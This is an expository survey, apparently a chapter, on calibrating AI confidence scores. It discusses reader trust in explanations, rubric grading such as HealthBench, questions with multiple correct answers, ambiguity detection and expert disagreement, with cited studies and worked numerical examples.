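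GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but participants relied more often on Japanese replies that expressed confidence or doubt. The rate for strongly confident openings was 79% in Japanese and 66% in English. Rathi and colleagues multiplied these rates by how often GPT-4o's strongly confident answers were wrong. They estimate that a reader would rely on a wrong answer in 11.7% of such cases in Japanese and 7.5% in English. Translating a calibrated answer word for word may therefore leave it uncalibrated for its new readers.

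### Confidence from length and tone

Readers also judge an answer by the explanation around it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right. With ordinary explanations, the readers' estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. The models' own confidence, taken from token probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. The experiment is mainly about readers, though the models it used are now obsolete.

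In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the model sounded ("I am sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") and the length of its explanations. Readers were more confident in the answer when the model sounded surer. They were also more confident after long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, than after short ones, and least confident after a nine-word statement giving only the answer and how sure the model was. But the AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word statements, so the extra text made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

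Tone can help readers if it matches a sound confidence score. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the trials in which the tone happened to match the model's confidence. In those trials, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Participants who also had to answer the questions themselves did not become more accurate, perhaps because they had little relevant knowledge of their own.

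The effect may not increase steadily with length. In Friedman, Wang and colleagues' *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), 24 professionals judged a model's answers to 15 reasoning problems, with explanations of 42 to 150 words. They caught an estimated 25% of wrong answers with short explanations, 54% with medium ones and 31% with long ones. But only seven of the answers were wrong, about two per length, so the medium-length errors may simply have been easier to spot.

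What an explanation argues may matter more than its length. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave school leavers difficult science and mathematics problems with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. The rates for wrong answers below are derived from the paper's reported precision and recall.

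| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. The full reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2, and people who read it made as many correct judgments as people who saw both sides. With fewer than 200 judgments per group, most of these differences could be due to chance.

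Readers accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against. If that result holds up, such arguments would suit a doctor for whom acting on a wrong answer is worse than checking a right one. A developer can test for the same effect by including a group that sees no explanation and reporting acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, because overall trust could rise if readers accepted more of either.

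## Predicting a rubric score

Checking an answer's claims doesn't reveal what the answer left out, and it leaves advice unscored. To cover both, many testers mark open-ended answers against a rubric, which is a list of criteria that are each worth points. The resulting score measures how many points an answer earned, not how likely anything is to be true, although it looks like a confidence score because it usually falls between 0 and 1.

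### How HealthBench marks an answer

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is a widely used medical test of this kind. According to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, most of them generated by models, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Each rubric item consists of a criterion, a number of points and a record of whether the answer met the criterion (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

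A criterion has positive points if it describes something a good answer does and negative points if it describes a mistake, so an answer that "meets" a negative criterion has made that mistake. The score is the total points for the criteria the answer meets, divided by the highest possible total. Good content can make up for a mistake, and an answer with enough mistakes can have a total below zero.

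The grader is GPT-4.1, which marks each criterion in a separate request. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied the same procedure to 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, and needed 41,180 requests. Researchers can check the grader against 60,896 grades from physicians, who don't always agree with each other. But those grades cover only 34 "consensus" criteria that many conversations share. In the AI Overviews study, 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation, so researchers can't use the physicians' grades to check the grader directly on them.

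*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival test, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for ranking one criterion above another and doesn't formally tie its criteria to medical evidence. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) used a language model to compare the criteria in a newer set, HealthBench Professional, with treatment guidelines. The model found support for 881 of the 985 criteria that concerned medical content, or 89%. Another 28 contradicted the guidelines, so an answer that followed the guidelines could lose points. This check doesn't show whether the point values are reasonable.

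### Four meanings of "rubric confidence"

Here is an invented rubric for the pneumonia answer, with the chance that the answer meets each criterion. The three chances are independent.

| Criterion | Points | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the dose and the length of the course | +5 | 0.9 |
| Asks whether the patient has diabetes | +3 | 0.6 |
| Recommends the drugs even for mild pneumonia | −4 | 0.2 |

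The highest possible total is 8. The expected total is 0.9 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 = 5.5, which is 0.69 of the maximum. To score at least 0.75, the answer has to meet both positive criteria and avoid the negative one, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.43.

A "rubric confidence" for this answer could therefore be any of four numbers.

| What the number refers to | Value | What to test it against |
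|---|---|---|
| The answer asks about diabetes | 0.60 | The mark on that criterion |
| The expected score | 0.69 | The average score of similar answers |
| The answer scores at least 0.75 | 0.43 | Pass or fail at 0.75 |
| The grader's mark on the diabetes criterion is right | 0.90, say | A physician's mark on the same criterion |

The expected score of 0.69 is an average, not a probability. No answer can score 0.69 on this rubric, and the most likely score is 1. A developer who used 0.69 as the probability of scoring at least 0.75 would get a Brier score of about 0.31, worse than the 0.25 they would get by always predicting 0.5.

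The chance of passing also depends on the tester's pass mark. Lowering the mark to 0.6 raises the chance to 0.72, because answers whose only failure is not asking about diabetes now pass. As with claims, dependence between the criteria also affects the chance. If the three criteria weren't independent, the chance of reaching 0.75 could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.60, while the expected score would stay at 0.69.

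The grader's certainty is about whether the mark is right, so it can be high even when the answer is poor. For example, a grader can be 99% sure that an answer doesn't ask about diabetes. Grading errors still affect the recorded score, though testers can partly correct for them. If each mark has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that the recorded score reaches 0.75 falls from 0.43 to 0.35.

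### High scores and wrong answers

Even physicians can score poorly on a rubric. Zheng and colleagues built a Chinese benchmark with 30 equally weighted criteria per case, and had physicians answer 285 of the cases for other physicians to mark. The average answer met about 10 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. The physicians left out much of what the rubric required, perhaps because they wrote more briefly than a model would, so the 34% is not their chance of being right.

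The researchers added a threshold to this average. An answer earns nothing unless it meets at least ten criteria, and then earns 1/21 of the full score for the tenth and each one after it. This rule lowered GPT-5.2's result from 52.1% to 32.9%. Nearly all of that drop comes from the formula, although Zheng and colleagues attribute such drops to answers that collect scattered points without reaching the threshold. If every answer had met 15.6 criteria, GPT-5.2's actual average, all would have passed the threshold and the result would still have been 31.6%. The share of answers that meet at least ten criteria would be easier to interpret, and each answer would get a yes-or-no label.

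Rubric scores can also be compared with an exact check. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 24 problems about which genes are active where in a tissue. One was to identify which gene programs characterise the parts of a lung tumour most closely related to its distant metastases. A run passed only if its final answer matched the stored one. Separately, four language models marked the agent's working against a rubric of key decisions.

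Of 792 runs, 5.9% passed the exact check. Of the 770 runs that all four graders marked, 94.2% had a mean rubric score above zero. A single point is enough for a score above zero, so this comparison overstates the difference between the two measures. The average rubric scores are more informative, at 72% for runs that passed and 46% for runs that failed. Someone who read the rubric score as the chance of passing would have expected nearly half of the runs to pass, when about one in 17 did.

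The rubric scores helped rank the runs, with an AUROC of 0.79, but only 34% of runs in the top tenth of scores passed. Some models also earned higher rubric scores than others even after the researchers controlled for the task and the result of the exact check, so the graders may have rewarded a style of working. Diks and colleagues call the scores useful for diagnosis but "not calibrated substitutes" for the exact check. They acknowledge that the exact check can reject a valid conclusion that the benchmark's designers didn't anticipate.

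A medical answer can score well and still contain a dangerous mistake. *NPCBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 103 consultation questions about a cancer of the upper throat. An answer gained points for meeting requirements, lost two for each major error and one for each minor error, and could not score below zero. GPT-5.1 came first with 58.4 out of 100, yet 14.6% of its answers contained a major error and 40.8% a minor one. A score of 58 doesn't show whether an answer was incomplete or was thorough but included a harmful recommendation.

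The true error rates may be higher. In a comparison with physicians, the grading model detected only 52% of the criteria that physicians marked as present. A missed criterion lowers the score if it describes good content and raises it if it describes an error.

### A rubric score that works better as confidence

*RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric score directly as confidence, with some success. The system writes programs that call external tools, such as a hotel booking service. Before a program runs, a language model writes a rubric based on the task and the tools' documentation, scores the program from 1 to 10, and revises it until the program scores 10, stops improving or reaches the limit on attempts. The researchers divided the score by 10 and compared it with whether the program produced the right result.

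Without correction using labelled examples, the scores had an ECE of 0.106 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.115 for GPT-4.1, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.76. A smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, had an ECE of 0.165, but 87% of its programs with a perfect 10 worked.

Two features probably explain why this works better than it would on HealthBench. First, every criterion concerns the same outcome, whether the program will work. Second, the score is not a simple sum of points, because a missing essential step keeps it low no matter what else is right, and a program can get 10 only if the grader finds no violations.

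The score's accuracy still depends on the documentation. When LeVine and colleagues replaced the documented parameter names with wrong ones, GPT-4o succeeded on 42% of tasks with the rubric and 60% without it, because the system rewrote working code to match the faulty documentation. They conclude that where documentation may be wrong, a high score shows agreement with the documentation rather than correctness.

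### Errors that don't change the score

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a rubric score falls when an answer becomes wrong. The researchers took answers that OpenAI's o3 model gave to medical questions, had another model insert one error into a copy of each, and graded both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

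On HealthBench, the most common result was a tie between the original and its faulty copy. The AUROC for telling them apart was 0.599, so the original ranked higher only about 20 percentage points more often than the copy did. On HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question, performance was close to chance.

Graders did best on errors that the rubric's writers could foresee, such as recommending the wrong treatment or telling a patient with chest pain to wait. They were especially poor at catching wrong doses and numerical cut-offs, although the clinical reviewers agreed such errors were serious. A physician can write a criterion for the right drug but can't list every wrong dose. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold overdose received the same score as the safe version.

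Even perfect predictions of the rubric score wouldn't distinguish the safe answer from the overdose. Both answers get the same score, so the best prediction is the same for both, and it would pass a calibration test against the rubric. A doctor who needs the dose to be right needs a separate confidence score for the claim about the dose.

Using a different grader doesn't solve the problem. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 regraded 2,039 pairs, ties remained the most common result for each. The graders differed most on generic criteria, such as whether an answer is accurate, because these don't include a specific fact to check, so the grader has to rely on its own knowledge. In a separate test on pairs of correct and false answers, more specific rubrics brought the graders' results closer together.

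Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add a criterion for each type of error. This caught 91% of fabricated evidence and 62% of wrong treatments, but the grader also flagged genuine studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended. The second was to search for evidence on every claim. This caught the planted error in about 78% of 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct.

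### What rubrics can measure

Searching for evidence can't catch omissions, and Farrow and colleagues left them out of that test. A rubric can catch them by including an item for whether the answer mentions a particular warning.

One case in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark involves a patient on cancer immunotherapy who may have developed lung inflammation as a side effect. All 11 models left out the same specialist tests and treatment steps, and lost points for it.

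Rubrics can also reward an answer for being useful. A criterion may give points for requesting missing information, sending an urgent case to hospital or using words that a patient would understand. None of these is a factual claim in the text, but a doctor would care about all of them.

For long tasks, a rubric can show how far an agent got. In the spatial biology test, Diks and colleagues read 75 runs and found that some had done most of the analysis correctly before choosing the wrong final target. Others had skipped the analysis and relied on hints in the task's vocabulary. Both kinds of run fail the exact check, but a developer would address the two problems differently.

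These advantages depend on which criteria earn points. In the Chinese benchmark, models met 60% of the generic criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 39% of those about the medical content of the particular case. Testers should report results for the two groups separately, as with easy claims.

### Choosing criteria that graders can apply

If graders can't agree on whether an answer meets a criterion, nobody can predict the mark well. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, therefore keep only criteria on which several grading models usually agree. They measure agreement on each criterion by adding one to the number of answers on which all the graders agree, then dividing by the total number of answers plus two. A criterion with agreement on nine answers out of ten gets 10/12, or 0.83, and one with agreement on eight gets 0.75. At their strictest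 cutoff of 0.80, they would keep only the first.

On a set of legal tasks, this filter raised agreement between the models' majority mark and human marks from 0.60 to 0.74 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. On HealthBench it brought no gain, because the researchers had only two graders there and the method needs at least three.

They then choose the criteria that best separate strong systems from weak ones. For financial decision tasks, 49 criteria chosen this way reproduced the systems' ranking as well as 131 chosen at random. Testing with fewer criteria requires much less marking, since each criterion is marked separately.

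But a shorter rubric that ranks systems well may be worse for judging a single answer. The method gives no value to a criterion that every system fails, because it doesn't affect the ranking, yet that criterion might check for a warning a doctor needs. Agreement among models can also reflect a shared bias. On the legal tasks, the grading models marked 56% to 63% of criteria as met, while humans marked 47%. Removing criteria also changes the target proposition, so a tester should predict and report the score on the final rubric, not the original one.

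### Whether graders know when they are wrong

If a grader's confidence in its own marks were reliable, a person would need to check only the low-confidence ones. Most of the evidence here comes from students' science answers. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven open models decide whether an answer met a rubric item. The models' decisions matched the correct label about three-quarters of the time.

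| Source of the grader's confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.166 | 0.223 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.229 | 0.241 |
| Token probabilities | 0.235 | 0.244 |

Of the three methods, stated confidence did best, and it needed only one request per mark. But all three did worse than giving every mark the same confidence, equal to the graders' average accuracy, which would have produced a Brier score of about 0.19. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, roughly matched that score with its stated confidence.

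The main problem is that the graders' confidence was almost always high. All five samples agreed on about 90% of marks, and 86% of the confidence scores from the other two methods were above 0.8. For the larger models, token probabilities separated right marks from wrong ones better than stated confidence did on two of the three datasets, so the advantage of stated confidence is mostly that its overall level is closer to the graders' actual accuracy. In the best case, a school that accepted errors in 5% of automatic marks could have automated only about a fifth of the marking.

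In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) got better results by combining these three signals with the length of the student's answer and a measure of its ambiguity. They measured ambiguity by grouping similar answers and looking at how mixed the human marks were within each group. A program trained on about 450 human-marked answers turned all of this into one confidence score.

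When people graded the 40% of answers with the lowest confidence, accuracy on the rest was about 90%, compared with 70% for all answers. The gains were smaller without the ambiguity measure. Some of the improvement may come from the training, because a program that learns from human marks can partly act as another grader.

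## Questions with more than one right answer

Most tests of confidence scores use questions with one right answer. A question can have more than one because people can read it in different ways, or because it is clear but several answers are right. In both cases, "the probability that my answer is correct" and "the probability that this is the expected answer" can be very different numbers. (Experts can also disagree about a clear question, which is a separate problem.)

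"When did *The Office* end?" is ambiguous because the British series ended in 2003 and the American one in 2013. Suppose 70% of askers mean the American series, and a model answers 2013 with a 98% chance of being right about that series. The chance that 2013 is the answer the asker expected is then about 69% (0.70 × 0.98).

The question "What is an over-the-counter drug I can take for a headache?" is clear but has several right answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, imagine a model that answers it 20 times, giving ibuprofen 12 times, acetaminophen (paracetamol) six times and a wrong answer twice. A reply picked at random has a 90% chance of being correct. But if confidence is the share of replies that give the same answer, ibuprofen gets 0.6 and acetaminophen only 0.3. If the tester expected acetaminophen,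 only 30% of the replies match the expected answer.

### Answer spread and model ignorance

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why agreement works as a confidence signal on single-answer questions and can fail on others. They assume that each question has a true distribution of answers, p\*, which gives every right answer a share. The model has its own distribution, p, which a tester can estimate from repeated samples. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

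cross-entropy(p\*, p) = entropy(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

The entropy of p\* measures the spread of the true answers and is zero when there is only one. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and is zero when the two are identical. Researchers call the first quantity aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty, and learning more can reduce only the second.

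The next table applies the formula to two questions. The first has only one right answer, Canberra. The second asks for one princess in the film *Frozen*, and Tomov and colleagues estimate true shares of 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. The model distributions are invented.

| Model's answers | Spread of model's answers | Spread of true answers | Distance from truth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
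| Canberra 0.99, Sydney 0.01 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Canberra 0.67, Sydney 0.33 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Elsa 0.99, Anna 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.53 |
| Elsa 0.67, Anna 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |

The model with the more varied answers is further from the truth on the Canberra question but closer to it on the *Frozen* question.

Tomov and colleagues prove that the Canberra pattern holds in general when there is one right answer. The distance is then minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to that answer. A model that spreads its answers evenly over four possibilities gives the right one a probability of at most 25%, so its distance is at least log 4, or 1.39. A large spread therefore guarantees a large distance.

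A small spread guarantees less, because the model's top answer may be right, which makes the distance tiny, or wrong, which makes it very large. Tomov and colleagues can prove only that a model with a low average error can't be confidently wrong very often. That helps little on the hard science questions where Ding found gpt-4.1's consistent answers wrong about half the time.

When a question has several right answers, how much a model's answers vary is not a reliable sign of how much it knows. The model may vary its answers because it knows all the right ones, or repeat one answer because it doesn't know the others.

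### What the answers alone can't reveal

Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula, entropy or otherwise, can separate the two if its only input is the model's answer distribution. For any distribution the model gives over K possible answers, the true distribution could be identical, and the distance between them would be zero. But the only right answer could instead be the one to which the model assigns the lowest probability. That probability is at most 1/K, so the distance would be at least log K. The formula has the same input in both cases, so it must return the same number.

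Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose three models each name a different component of the fire triangle (heat, fuel and oxygen) with complete certainty. Their disagreement is the maximum possible, but averaging their predictions gives each component a probability of one third, which is almost exactly the true distribution in Tomov and colleagues' data.

The proof covers only the worst case, so the spread of answers could still track ignorance on most real questions. A method that uses more than the answer distribution might also distinguish spread caused by ignorance from spread caused by several right answers. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) proposes one such method, which trains a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question. The model predicts the first answer, then predicts the second with the first as input. If its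 first prediction already matches the true distribution of answers, being given the first answer doesn't improve its prediction of the second.

Suppose two models each give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. The first puts all its probability on the coin being fair, while the second splits its probability equally between the coin landing heads 90% of the time and 10% of the time. After one head, the first model still predicts 50% for the next toss. The second now gives 90% probability to the coin favouring heads, so it predicts 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Multiplying the second model's original prediction by the change gives 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, which is the variance of the coin's chance of heads under the probabilities that model assigned before the toss. For the first model, the same calculation gives zero.

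Johnson and colleagues prove that this works for any model calibrated on pairs. They tested it on ambiguous images, artificial language and a navigation task, but not on a commercial chatbot. The method also needs two independent answers to each training question, which ordinary text rarely contains.

### The test on ambiguous questions

To test existing scores, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They took clear questions with several answers from MAQA, a dataset by Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024), and questions that can be read in several ways from an older dataset, AmbigQA. They estimated each answer's share by counting how often it appears in English Wikipedia together with the question's keywords, using a language model to check that the passage states the fact. For the fire triangle, they counted heat 31 times, fuel 32 times and oxygen 25 times.

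The measure was the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score is also the one on which the model is further from the true distribution. As with AUROC, 0.5 is guessing. Across six open models, semantic entropy scored as follows:

| Dataset | Type of question | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | One right answer | 0.73–0.91 |
| AmbigQA | Some with several readings | 0.57–0.67 |
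| MAQA | Clear, with several right answers | 0.52–0.59 |

Disagreement among three models did no better than chance on MAQA (0.50 to 0.51). Small programs trained to estimate the distance using a model's internal activity reached at most 0.65. On the most ambiguous questions, many scores did worse than chance at ranking the models' distance.

### Is frequency of mention the right target?

These results treat frequency of mention as the truth. Tomov and colleagues defend this by arguing that models do better on facts that text mentions more often, and that a model that imitated its training text perfectly would reproduce the text's frequencies. Counting mentions in two other large text collections gave similar results. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026), which reuses the data, also uses counts rather than disagreement among human labellers, since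 labellers can disagree because they make mistakes or interpret things differently. But Tomov and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that models approach these frequencies as their training data grow.

Even if models did, frequency would be the wrong target for most confidence scores. Elsa and Anna are equally good answers for someone who wants the name of one princess. A model that answers "Elsa" 99% of the time and "Anna" otherwise is always right, yet it has the largest distance in the table above. In medicine, relying on the counts could cause harm, since a drug may be mentioned often only because it is old or controversial. Frequency is a sensible target for imitating text, but a confidence score should predict whether the answer is one of the right ones.

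The near-random results therefore show that spread is a poor indicator of how closely a model matches Wikipedia, but it may still detect wrong answers. Its performance dropped much less in tests against correctness. In their original MAQA experiments, Yang and colleagues had models list every answer and checked how well token entropy predicted which ones were right. On factual questions, the AUROC fell from 0.72 on single-answer questions to 0.64 on multi-answer ones for Qwen1.5 7B and stayed at 0.69 for Mistral 7B, both old, small models.

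Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled test, with 12,000 questions that have one, two, four or six right answers. The questions follow fixed templates, such as "Name one person who received this award between these years", so widening the range of years adds answers without changing much else. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Right answers | Accuracy | Agreement | Stated confidence |
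|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 51% | 95% |
| 2 | 55% | 49% | 95% |
| 4 | 60% | 40% | 93% |
| 6 | 62% | 36% | 92% |

Questions with more right answers were easier, but both kinds of confidence were lower on them. Agreement was nearly calibrated on single-answer questions but 26 points too low on questions with six answers. Stated confidence was still 30 points too high on the six-answer questions. The warning that multiple answers make models look underconfident therefore applies to agreement but not to every score. Agreement remained useful for finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.80 on single-answer questions and 0.75 on an equal mix of all four kinds.

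Agreement dropped nearly three times as much for the 70B model as for the 8B model in the same family. According to Wang and colleagues, this is because the larger model can give more of the right answers, so its replies are spread across more of them.

Their remedy is to add up the token probabilities of all the different answers the model samples. (Adding up their shares of the samples would be useless, since shares always total 1.) This raised the AUROC on the mixed set from 0.753 to 0.767. However, the sum is a score for the question, not for any one answer. If the model answers ibuprofen in one sample and an antibiotic in another, both get the same confidence.

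### Why unclear questions can look safe

When a question has several right answers, a model looks less certain than it should. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Don't You Know?* that unclear questions often make a model look too certain. They made 539 sets of three related questions, which GPT-5 drafted and people checked. One question in each set has a single right answer, another accepts any of several (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third lacks a detail needed to answer it.

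When N answers are equally good, a well-informed model gives each a probability of 1/N, so a score based on that probability makes the model look less certain as N grows. On the unclear questions, the five models tested almost never asked what the user meant. They picked one reading and answered it, often consistently, so uncertainty was lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. Goloburda and colleagues call these uncertainty scores "deflated", but this comparison doesn't show that removing the detail from a clear question made the model more certain.

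They measured how well each score picks out the answers to withhold, on a scale where 0 is random order and 1 is the best possible order. For unclear questions, only a request for clarification counted as correct.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
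| Probability of the answer's wording | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The reliability of stated confidence fell most on questions with several right answers, although it fell little for GPT-4.1. None of the models tested was a reasoning model, and reasoning models might be better at detecting a missing detail.

### Using ambiguity to predict errors

If the meaning of a score depends on the kind of question, knowing the kind should help to interpret it. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, trained one small program to predict errors on clear questions and another for ambiguous ones. A third estimates the probability a that a question is ambiguous, and the final prediction is

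(1 − a) × clear-question prediction + a × ambiguous-question prediction.

For Qwen3 14B on TriviaQA, this raised the same withholding measure from 0.64 to 0.76 when semantic entropy was the only uncertainty score. With six scores combined, the measure rose only from 0.787 to 0.795. About 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, although researchers, including Tomov and colleagues, usually treat each one as having a single answer.

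Whether ambiguity itself helped is less clear. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues used the actual ambiguity labels instead of the estimates, semantic entropy reached only 0.67. They suggest that a graded estimate is more informative than a yes-or-no label. The estimates had an AUROC of only 0.62 for ambiguity itself on TriviaQA, so they may also pick up something else, such as how hard the question is.

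Their own example raises the same doubt. *Pac-Man* has 256 levels, or 21 if you count only those before the difficulty stops rising. For the question of how many levels the game has, semantic entropy alone gave a 74% chance of error, and adding the ambiguity estimate cut this to zero. But the ambiguity estimate was 0.53, barely above the 0.44 for a clear question about how many lines a sonnet has.

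### Listing the readings

A more direct way to detect an unclear question is to have a model list what it could mean. Earlier methods also listed the possible readings, but then answered the question under each one and compared the answers. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue that the answers are unnecessary and can mislead. For example, "When did *The Office* end?" could refer to the British or the American series. If a model doesn't know when the British one ended and guesses 2013 for both, the answers match and the method misses the ambiguity. The method can also mistake a clear question for an ambiguous one if the model answers two wordings of the same reading differently.

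Their method has four steps:

1. A language model lists possible clarifications of the question.
2. It groups those that mean the same thing.
3. It can also estimate how likely each reading is. Most people who ask whose face is on the ten-dollar bill mean the American one, but some mean the Canadian or Australian one.
4. The entropy of the readings is the ambiguity score.

Across three datasets, this method detected ambiguity with an average AUROC of 0.633, against 0.609 for the best method that compares answers, and it generated 4 to 26 times less text. Most of the advantage came from questions that a model must turn into database queries, where one reading of the question can have many correct queries. On AmbigQA the two approaches were nearly tied. An AUROC of 0.63 is still weak, so many unclear questions would go undetected.

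A system that lists a question's possible readings can also find ambiguity that doesn't affect the answer. In "What is the tallest building in the world?", height could be measured to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, but the answer may be the same for both. A system that only needs to score the immediate answer should therefore list the readings and then compare their answers.

Some researchers look for ambiguity in the model's internal activity instead. *U-Space* (2026) compares how Qwen3.5 processes pairs of nearly identical questions. In one pair, a morning van holds 40 crates and an evening van holds 64, and the unclear version says "it" was three-quarters full without saying which van. The internal difference between the unclear and clear versions corresponds to words such as "ambiguous". When a question is missing a number, the difference corresponds to phrases such as "is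 unable to". A system might use this to decide whether to ask what the user means or ask for missing data, but the comparison covers only 12 pairs of each kind.

*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) used similar signals to guide further training. On AmbigQA, this cut Llama 3.3 70B's calibration error from 0.54 to 0.09. Ordinary further training cut it to 0.13, so the ambiguity signals account for only a small part of the improvement.

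### Ask, answer each reading, or state the assumption

When a system detects that a question may be unclear, it has three reasonable options, and the confidence score refers to something different in each. The table illustrates them with the invented figures for *The Office* and adds the common practice of choosing one interpretation without telling the user.

| What the system does | Reply | What the score refers to |
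|---|---|---|
| Asks | "Do you mean the British or the American series?" | Nothing yet; later, the answer to the clarified question |
| Answers each reading | "The British series ended in 2003, the American one in 2013." | Each date separately, for its own series |
| States its assumption | "The American series ended in 2013." | The date, given that reading (0.98) |
| Picks a reading silently | "2013" | The answer the asker wanted (0.69) |

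When a system picks one reading of a question without saying so, its confidence score has to include the chance that it misread the question. In general, the score is the sum, over all readings, of the probability of that reading times the probability that the answer is right under it. A system that gave 0.98 confidence to the answer "2013" without stating its reading would be overconfident by 29 points if the grader knew what each asker meant.

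Stating the assumed reading is usually the simplest fix, because the asker can see at once whether it is wrong. Answering each reading works well when there are only two or three. Asking which reading is meant makes most sense when there are many and a mistake would be serious. *Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" without mentioning anything that might make the drug unsafe.

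Liu and colleagues built a system that estimates ambiguity from a model's internal activity and asks for clarification when the estimate is high. It improved the accuracy of medical answers by an average of 9.48% across four open models. The unclear questions in the test were exam questions that a language model had made vaguer, so unclear questions from real patients may be harder to recognise. As with other abstentions, testers should report how often the system asks.

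A model doesn't need to ask for clarification when a clear question has several right answers. Its score should express confidence that the answer it gives is one of them, and the grader should accept any of them, which requires a reasonably complete list. If the user wants every right answer, each item needs its own score, along with a separate score for the chance that nothing is missing.

The line between the two kinds of question can depend on who is asking. Tomov and colleagues treat "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" as a clear question with several right answers, including metformin and sulfonylureas. That is reasonable for a student who wants to name a standard treatment. A patient's doctor would first ask about kidney function and other medicines, and the replies could rule out some of those drugs. A confidence of 0.95 in metformin could be right if it means that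 metformin is a recognised treatment, but far too high if it means that metformin is suitable for this patient.

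## Judgments on which experts disagree

The pneumonia answer ended by recommending corticosteroids. A tester can confirm all ten of the answer's factual claims without learning whether that recommendation is right. Suppose 70% of experts would endorse it. The right confidence score then depends on who supplies the label. The table assumes the tester picks experts at random from a large pool.

| Label | Right score | Calculation |
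|---|---|---|
| One expert's verdict | 0.70 | The share who endorse the advice |
| Majority of three experts | 0.78 | 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 |
| Majority of 11 | 0.92 | Chance of at least six endorsements |
| Majority of 101 | Above 0.9999 | Chance of at least 51 endorsements |

Testers usually add graders to make labels more reliable, but when experts disagree, adding graders also changes the target proposition. Over many recommendations like this one, a model that always reports 0.70 is perfectly calibrated against single experts. It is underconfident by 8 points against panels of three and by 30 points against panels of 101.

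Small panels also hide disagreement. Two experts would give the same verdict on 58% of such recommendations, and three would be unanimous on 37%.

None of these scores is the probability that the recommendation is right, because the 30% who reject it may have understood the evidence better. To estimate that probability, a tester first has to decide what would make the recommendation right.

### Is there a truth to be confident in?

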